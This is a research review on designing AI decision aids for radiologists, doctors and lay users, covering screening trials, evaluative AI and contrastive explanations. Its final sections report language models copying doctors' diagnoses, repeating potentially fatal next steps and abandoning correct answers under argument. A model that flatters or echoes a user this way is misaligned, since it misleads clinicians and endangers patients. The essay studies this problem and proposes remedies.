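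| Alerts that radiologists accepted | 1,077 |
| Women called back for more tests as a result | 541 |
| Cancers found | 204 |

Radiologists saw an alert on fewer than one mammogram in 100. They accepted 48% of the alerts and found one cancer for every 11 alerts. The 204 cancers found this way were 12% of the cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is a little too strong, because every mammogram had two readers, and for 152,970 of the women only one reader used the software. The other reader might have caught some of these cancers anyway.

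After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and called back about the same share of women. The 204 cancers found through the safety net come to 0.8 per 1,000, so the safety net could account for most of the difference. But the study did not assign women at random. Radiologists chose when to use the software, sometimes after seeing how the AI had rated the mammogram. The comparison group had no AI, so the study did not test whether the safety net works better than showing every mark from the start.

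The acceptance rate was much higher than that of the veterinary radiologists, who changed about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. The safety net's alerts were rare, marked a place to look and required a response. Accepting one committed the radiologist only to a discussion with colleagues, not to a diagnosis. Any of these features might explain why radiologists took the alerts more seriously. They spent a median of 99 seconds on mammograms the AI rated highly suspicious, compared with 30 seconds on those it left unrated, although the suspicious ones would have taken longer anyway.

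The safety net gives no alert when the radiologist overlooks a cancer and the AI does not rate it highly suspicious. These missed cancers can be counted only after they cause symptoms or show up at a later screening. The same follow-up should show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right. The safety net also does not prevent false alarms by radiologists, because it responds only when a radiologist has called a mammogram normal.

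Shared misses are a particular worry because the software also tagged 59% of the mammograms in the AI group as normal, and radiologists could see this tag before they started reading. They spent a median of 16 seconds on these mammograms and found 20 cancers among them, or 1.3 per 10,000. Radiologists in the comparison group found 25 cancers among the mammograms that the AI had classed as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. The tag may have led some radiologists to miss cancers, but the numbers are small, and radiologists may have moved the more worrying mammograms to their usual software. Radiologists using the AI also called back a slightly larger share of the women whose mammograms it classed as normal (1.2% against 1.1%), which does not suggest that they had stopped looking for cancer.

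### When the tiebreakers overrule a correct alarm

A study of British breast screening tested tiebreakers more realistically. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second of the two original readers with an AI on past mammograms from 45,602 women. Pairs of readers then settled disagreements between the first reader and the AI. At one of the two centres, they also reviewed cases that both had recommended calling back. Unlike the tiebreakers in the simulated trees, these readers could see what the AI had marked.

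The final decisions were about as accurate as those based on two human readers. The AI halved the number of initial readings but led to 53% more cases needing a decision from a pair.

The women's later records show that the pairs dismissed many correct flags. Before the pairs met, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings and 34% of those found at the next screening. After the pairs decided, 9% and 8% were still flagged. The pairs overruled the AI on 93 women it had correctly flagged, but the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 whose cancer the researchers could locate. The pairs also cleared many healthy women whom the first reader or the AI had flagged, which raised the share of healthy women correctly cleared from 88.2% to 96.8%.

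The pairs were therefore good at removing false alarms but poor at recognising early cancers that only the AI had picked up. A tiebreaker who knows that an AI flagged a case may also judge it differently. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of deciding correctly if that reading came from an AI instead of a person. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

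Some screening programmes may soon stop having radiologists read many mammograms. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, Vara, which makes the PRAIM software, has European approval for a version that can report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. Eisemann and colleagues estimated from their own data that, under such a policy, radiologists would have called back 15% fewer women than in the comparison group and the programme would have found 16.7% more cancers, compared with 17.6% more when radiologists read everything.

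Without a radiologist's reading, the 20 cancers that radiologists found on mammograms the AI had tagged as normal would have been missed. The company says that with the new version, radiologists go back to reading every mammogram at a site if its performance signals move outside set limits. That could catch a change in the equipment or the patients, but a single unusual mammogram that the AI confidently misreads would not move those signals, and no radiologist would have read it and could disagree with the AI.

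## Can an explanation be built around the person's own answer?

Conditional display uses a person's first answer only to decide whether to show the model's output. In other designs, the first answer shapes the output, which might be a criticism of the person's plan, evidence for and against it, or an explanation of why the model's answer differs. Some related designs have made people less likely to repeat a model's mistakes, but the clearest results come from hiding the model's answer, not from asking for the person's. There is little evidence that any of these designs helps people notice outliers. Letting the AI read the person's answer also creates a new risk that it will repeat that answer.

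### Comments on a doctor's plan

In 1983 Langlotz and Shortliffe described a medical program that critiqued the doctor's plan. They had adapted it from a consultation system, a program that gives advice. ATTENDING, another program from that year, also critiqued a doctor's management plan.

A critiquing system needs the doctor's plan first, because its output is a critique of that plan. But its comments are limited by the knowledge built into it. On a case it was not designed for, it may criticise a good plan or fail to flag a bad one. For this reason, Guerlain and colleagues' 1999 study of a critiquing program for identifying antibodies in blood included cases outside the program's competence.

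The three-bathroom apartment would cause the same problem. A critic based on the price formula would mark Anna's $900,000 estimate as $600,000 too low, and she would have to work out for herself that the critic was wrong.

### Bluster and Prudence

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two hypothetical friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always gives an opinion and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, offers evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise, but never gives you an answer. When Miller described them at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

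Most decision aids work like Bluster. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which would work like Prudence. He argues mainly that people can't blindly follow a recommendation if they aren't given one. He also thinks the design suits experts, who narrow the options by intuition and then look for evidence about each one. He recommends it for important decisions that come up rarely enough to leave time for exploring.

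To build such a system, a designer needs a way to say how strongly each fact counts for or against an answer. One method, called weight of evidence, compares how common a feature is under one hypothesis with how common it is under the others:

weight of evidence = log [ P(feature, if the hypothesis is true) / P(feature, if another is true) ]

A positive weight is evidence for the hypothesis and a negative one is evidence against it. Suppose the hypothesis is that an apartment is high-priced, and 30% of high-priced apartments have three bathrooms, compared with 5% of the rest. Having three bathrooms then has a weight of log 6, or about 1.8. If 10% of high-priced apartments and 40% of the rest have one bedroom, having one bedroom has a weight of −1.4. The two weights add up to about 0.4, which is slight evidence for a high price.

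The sum shows nothing odd about the apartment, although hardly any apartment has both features. Simple versions of the method treat features as independent, so a third bathroom counts the same however many bedrooms there are. Even if the model accounted for the combination, the sum could still look ordinary, because weight of evidence is a ratio, and a case that is very improbable under every hypothesis can still produce an ordinary ratio. Someone relying on weight of evidence would need a separate warning that the case was unusual.

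### Taking the recommendation away

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested this method with 302 online participants. Participants saw six features of each of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, and judged how likely its price was to be low, medium or high. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without being told which answer it supported. A third, the evaluative group, saw the evidence for and against all three answers, but no recommendation.

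| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden answer | Evidence on all three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the model's answer when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Gave a different answer when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The Brier score penalises people most for being confident and wrong. The evaluative group had the best score and took no longer than the others.

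The model was wrong on half of the houses, which favours any design that makes people follow it less. The evaluative group repeated the model's mistakes 20.6 percentage points less often than the group that saw a recommendation, but it also rejected the model's correct answers 6.6 points more often. Even if everyone who avoided a mistake had chosen the right price, the evaluative design would produce more right answers only if the model was wrong more than about 24% of the time (6.6 / (6.6 + 20.6)).

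The experiment also had no group that worked without AI. People who saw evidence for the model's answer, but not the answer itself, often ignored the evidence and judged the house by its features. They still gave the model's wrong answer about as often as the evaluative group did, so people might have made many of the mistakes in both groups without AI.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gives similar but weaker evidence about withholding an AI's judgement. It compared raters' accuracy with and without different kinds of AI help. When the AI was wrong, showing raters its judgement with evidence and reasoning roughly halved their odds of being right. Showing the judgement with only the AI's confidence lowered the odds by 30%, which was barely statistically significant. Showing the judgement alone, or giving help that left it out, lowered the odds by 16% to 29%, but none of these drops was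 statistically significant. Because a 29% drop is hardly different from a 30% drop, the results don't show that evidence is harmless without the judgement.

### Buttons that people press out of habit

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports less encouraging results. 375 people in Germany saw 20 facts about each of four workers and estimated the chance that the worker earned more than the median income. The evaluative group could press one button for evidence in favour and another for evidence against. The other groups had no AI, a recommendation, evidence shown automatically, or both a recommendation and evidence.

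The evaluative group had the worst average Brier score, 0.23, compared with 0.20 for people without AI and 0.17 for people who saw only a recommendation. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The differences between groups were not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the design did harm, but it shows no benefit either.

About 63% of the evaluative group opened both sets of evidence for all four workers, usually within a few seconds of each other. This looks more like opening everything on the screen than testing a hypothesis. When Kornowicz asked people afterwards how they had decided, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 of the workers' characteristics, and the evaluative group mentioned 1.6. The count is a rough measure because people with AI had something else to write about, but a design meant to make people examine the case would ideally have raised it.

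Prudence, as Miller described her, asks what you propose before she offers any evidence, and neither experiment tested that order. People judging house prices saw the evidence for every price from the start, and people judging incomes could open it before forming a view. The experiments tested whether it helps to remove the recommendation, and a designer can do that without asking for a first answer.

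### A lower bar for saying yes

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for effects that overall accuracy would not show. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. One group had no AI. Three groups received recommendations, alone or with further help, from an AI that was right 70% of the time. A fifth group explored evidence without a recommendation.

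The researchers used signal detection theory, which separates two things that affect how often people are right. Sensitivity is how well they can tell a real theme from a false one. The criterion is how much evidence they need before they say yes. It is calculated from the hit rate *H*, the share of real themes they accept, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of false themes they accept:

criterion = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

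Here *Z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A criterion of 0 is neutral, and a positive criterion means a person is reluctant to say yes.

Accuracy was about the same in all five groups, but the three recommendation designs lowered the criterion by 0.19 to 0.34. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from people with no AI. They took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation. Knowing more about the task did not protect people from the shift.

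Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. That may be too harsh, because the criterion started at about 1.16. People were very reluctant at first, and the recommendations moved them somewhat closer to neutral. In the researchers' example of forensic analysts, whether that is good depends on whether a false accusation or a missed culprit does more harm.

Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the designs. Withholding the recommendation kept people's standard of evidence the same as it would have been without AI, but it did not clearly help them notice anything they would otherwise have missed. A design could lower over-reliance in the same way, by making people less willing to say yes, whatever the case.

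*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that shows evidence for and against several skin-cancer diagnoses. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose having several models debate the hypotheses. This could help with an unusual case if the models tended to fail on different cases, but the paper sets out a research programme and doesn't test it on people.

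### Why this and not that?

People who ask for an explanation often want to know why the answer is one thing instead of another they had in mind. A contrastive explanation covers only the difference between the two. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested two ways of choosing the alternative: asking the person for their answer, or predicting what most people would say.

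In the experiment, 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggested pilates for her. The ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates. The contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, but pilates would do more for her flexibility. Another group chose an exercise before seeing an explanation that compared the AI's choice with theirs.

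Participants did five tasks alone, 14 with their assigned form of help, and five more alone. The researchers measured learning by the share of the last five tasks that participants got right, adjusted for their scores on the first five.

| Help during the 14 middle tasks | Right answers afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
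| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 43% |
| Contrast with a predicted answer | 47% |

People learned significantly more from the contrast with a predicted answer than from the ordinary explanation. The contrast with their own answer did not differ significantly from either in how much people learned. People who answered first felt less competent and less in control than people who saw the predicted alternative. So a designer may be able to get the benefit of a contrast without asking for a first answer, and users may prefer that.

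The AI was wrong on four of the 14 tasks. The researchers wanted its errors to be plausible, so on those tasks they had it suggest the exercise that lay people were most likely to choose wrongly. Someone who answered first and made the usual mistake would then see the AI give the same answer. With no difference to contrast, the software would show an ordinary explanation supporting the wrong answer. Conditional display also misses these shared mistakes, but here the person is also given reasons to feel confident.

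A contrastive explanation could work unusually well for the three-bathroom apartment. Anna's $900,000 is fairly close to the $816,000 that the formula would give for the same apartment with one bathroom, so an explanation of the gap between her price and the model's would consist mostly of the $700,000 that the formula adds for the second and third bathrooms. That would direct her attention to the feature that makes the model wrong. But software that explains why its answer is better than hers would present the bathrooms as a reason to raise her price. A neutral wording, such as simply stating that the bathrooms account for the difference, might serve her better.

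### Leaving some of the work to the person

A partial explanation gives part of the AI's solution and leaves the user to complete it. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people in one experiment relied less on wrong answers when they saw partial solutions than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw complete solutions. Perhaps people can find a mistake more easily when they can see every step. Completing a partial solution also differs from giving a first answer, because people follow an approach the AI has chosen.

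Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, describe a system that asks people for their opinion on each aspect of a case. People then discuss with a language model the aspects where their opinions differ from a specialised prediction model's, and can revise their views as they go. In an exploratory test on graduate admissions, this led to better decisions and more appropriate reliance on the AI than a conventional AI assistant with explanations.

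Asking about each feature separately should make it harder to overlook one. Anna would have to say what she thought of three bathrooms before the discussion began. But separate questions could also hide an odd combination, because neither one bedroom nor three bathrooms is strange on its own. A designer who wanted people to notice the combination would have to ask how the features fit together.

### Seventy clinicians and a second opinion

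*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test of building on a first answer. Seventy American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour, all drawn from real patients. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with detailed instructions for working with a doctor.

The doctors in one group gave the AI the case at the start and used its analysis while forming their own. Those in the other group first answered using ordinary resources, such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, which produced its own analysis and a table comparing the two. The table showed who had proposed each diagnosis, with a short critique. These doctors then had to decide whether to keep or revise their answers. The group that saw the AI's analysis first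 could also ask for a comparison.

Graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing where it came from. They gave credit for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis, and the next steps. The percentages below are shares of the available points, so a score of 85% doesn't mean that doctors made the right diagnosis in 85% of cases.

| | Average score |
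|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| AI as second opinion, after the doctor's answer | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which seems to be the median.)

Both ways of using the AI were significantly better than ordinary resources. The three-point difference between the two was not significant (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of the second opinion to 7.6 points in favour of the first). Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

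Doctors who started with the AI's analysis scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026). This result is less secure than it looks because the researchers used a simple t-test, which doesn't account for each doctor contributing several cases.

The 75% comes from the first answers of the same doctors who later received a second opinion, not from a separate group. Some of their improvement could therefore have come from looking at the case again, although the AI's high score makes it likely that most of it came from the AI's advice.

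These doctors were much more willing to reconsider than the veterinary radiologists, who changed only 70 of 10,560 answers. Fourteen of the 43 doctors in the second-opinion group never chatted with the AI beyond the required steps, but all 14 still changed something in their answers. A written comparison that requires a response may be harder to dismiss than a red triangle. The doctors also gave open-ended answers, and adding a diagnosis to a list is easier than admitting that a yes-or-no answer was wrong.

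Most of the revisions helped. The score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the 146 second-opinion cases and fell in 12. The trial included no deliberately wrong advice, so it can't show how either order affected over-reliance. Following the AI more closely was usually a good idea because it outscored the doctors.

When the AI described a patient as having a fever, one doctor replied that the case description didn't mention any fever. This doctor was in the group that saw the AI's analysis first, so people can sometimes spot an error without having recorded their own answer beforehand.

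### An AI that copies the doctor

The second-opinion design was meant to keep the doctor and the AI from influencing each other. The doctor answered without seeing the AI's analysis, and the AI had instructions to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answer. But the person running the sessions noticed that the AI's analysis often resembled the doctor's answer.

The researchers checked this after the trial with 58 analyses of two of the cases, half from each group. They compared the AI's list of diagnoses with the three that doctors had proposed on their own. The AI's list included all three in 1 of 29 analyses (3%) when the AI had not been given the doctor's answer, and in 14 of 29 (48%) when it had. For next steps, complete overlap was 24% without the doctor's answer and 52% with it.

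The evidence comes from only two cases, and another language model judged which diagnoses matched. Still, the gap in diagnoses is far too large to be explained by differences in wording.

A doctor who sees her own diagnoses in the AI's analysis will probably take this as confirmation. How much it should reassure her depends on whether the AI has copied them. Suppose she is right 70% of the time. An independent AI agrees with her in 90% of the cases where she is right and 20% of those where she is wrong. Then

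P(she is right, given agreement) = (0.70 × 0.90) / (0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20) ≈ 0.91

Now suppose that the AI copies her half of the time, whether or not she is right, and works independently otherwise. It will agree in 95% of the cases where she is right and 60% of those where she is wrong:

P(she is right, given agreement) = (0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60) ≈ 0.79

The AI's agreement is now much weaker evidence that she is right. Its disagreement is as informative as before, because in this example the AI disagrees only when it has worked independently. But it now disagrees with 40% of her mistakes instead of 80%, so she gets half as many warnings and can't tell which mistakes go unflagged. The hybrid confirmation tree avoids this problem because the person and the AI answer separately.

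### How much does a wrong answer mislead the AI?

Lopez, Everett and colleagues studied the copying on a larger scale in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026). They gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 versions of eight language models, which differed mainly in how much they reasoned before answering. Each model analysed a case alone, then with an expert's list of diagnoses that included the right one, then with a list that left it out. The researchers ran every combination 20 times.

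With the expert's list, the models included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, partly because they could copy it. With the misleading list, they included it 5.4 points less often, though the drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for the most resistant models. A doctor most needs a second opinion when her own list is misleading, because she has not thought of the right diagnosis.

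The misleading lists also came with next steps that could harm a patient. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that doctors had rated as potentially fatal, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%.

In a further test, the researchers argued with the models. When GPT-4o had chosen the wrong diagnosis, an argument for the right one changed its answer every time. When it had chosen correctly, an argument for a plausible wrong diagnosis changed its answer 97% of the time. Its agreement was therefore almost no indication of who was right. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering changed their answers much less often, accepting about 27% of the arguments for the right diagnosis and 6% to 7% of those for a wrong one.

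Asking doctors for their reasons as well as their answer won't reliably help. GPT-5 without its reasoning mode dropped a correct diagnosis 46% of the time when the doctor gave reasons for a wrong suggestion, and 17% of the time when the doctor gave none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped a correct diagnosis less often with reasons (43%) than without them (74%). Newer models may behave differently, so a clinic would have to test the one it uses.

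One simple remedy is to add a statement that the doctor was not confident in her reasoning. This restored most or all of the accuracy that three of the models had lost when given misleading lists, and kept the benefit of the expert lists. Another is to run the model many times and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half of the answers. With this filter, the models repeated 5% of the potentially fatal steps instead of 32%, and kept 73% of the helpful ones.

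Lopez and colleagues also suggest getting the AI's analysis before entering the doctor's, at least with models that are easily swayed by the doctor's answer. Software could send the case to the AI without her answer, store the result, and show it to her only after she had recorded her own. The AI could then compare the two answers in a second request. The two initial answers would be independent, and the doctor would still get an explanation that responds to hers.

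The apartment formula avoids this problem because it returns $1.5 million whatever Anna writes. The problem would arise if a language model explained that price to her and could change its explanation to agree with her.

### Evidence that points the wrong way

None of the newer experiments compared these designs on outliers. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that the AI might perform differently on atypical cases. Kornowicz chose workers for whom the model's predictions were about as accurate as usual. That is sensible for measuring ordinary performance, but it makes the sample unlikely to include a serious outlier.

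One house in the Ames experiments had a high price, but the model's evidence for a medium price was positive on every feature, and its evidence against a high price was strong. Le and colleagues report that all participants chose medium. The participants had no recommendation to follow, but the evidence led them to the same mistake as the model.

The researchers don't say whether the house was unusual in any way that participants could have seen. If it wasn't, they had no real chance of getting it right. They would have a chance with the three-bathroom apartment, because its layout is on the screen. To learn whether any of these designs helps people get such cases right, researchers would have to show participants misleading evidence about a visibly odd case and ask some of them to commit to a price before seeing the evidence.
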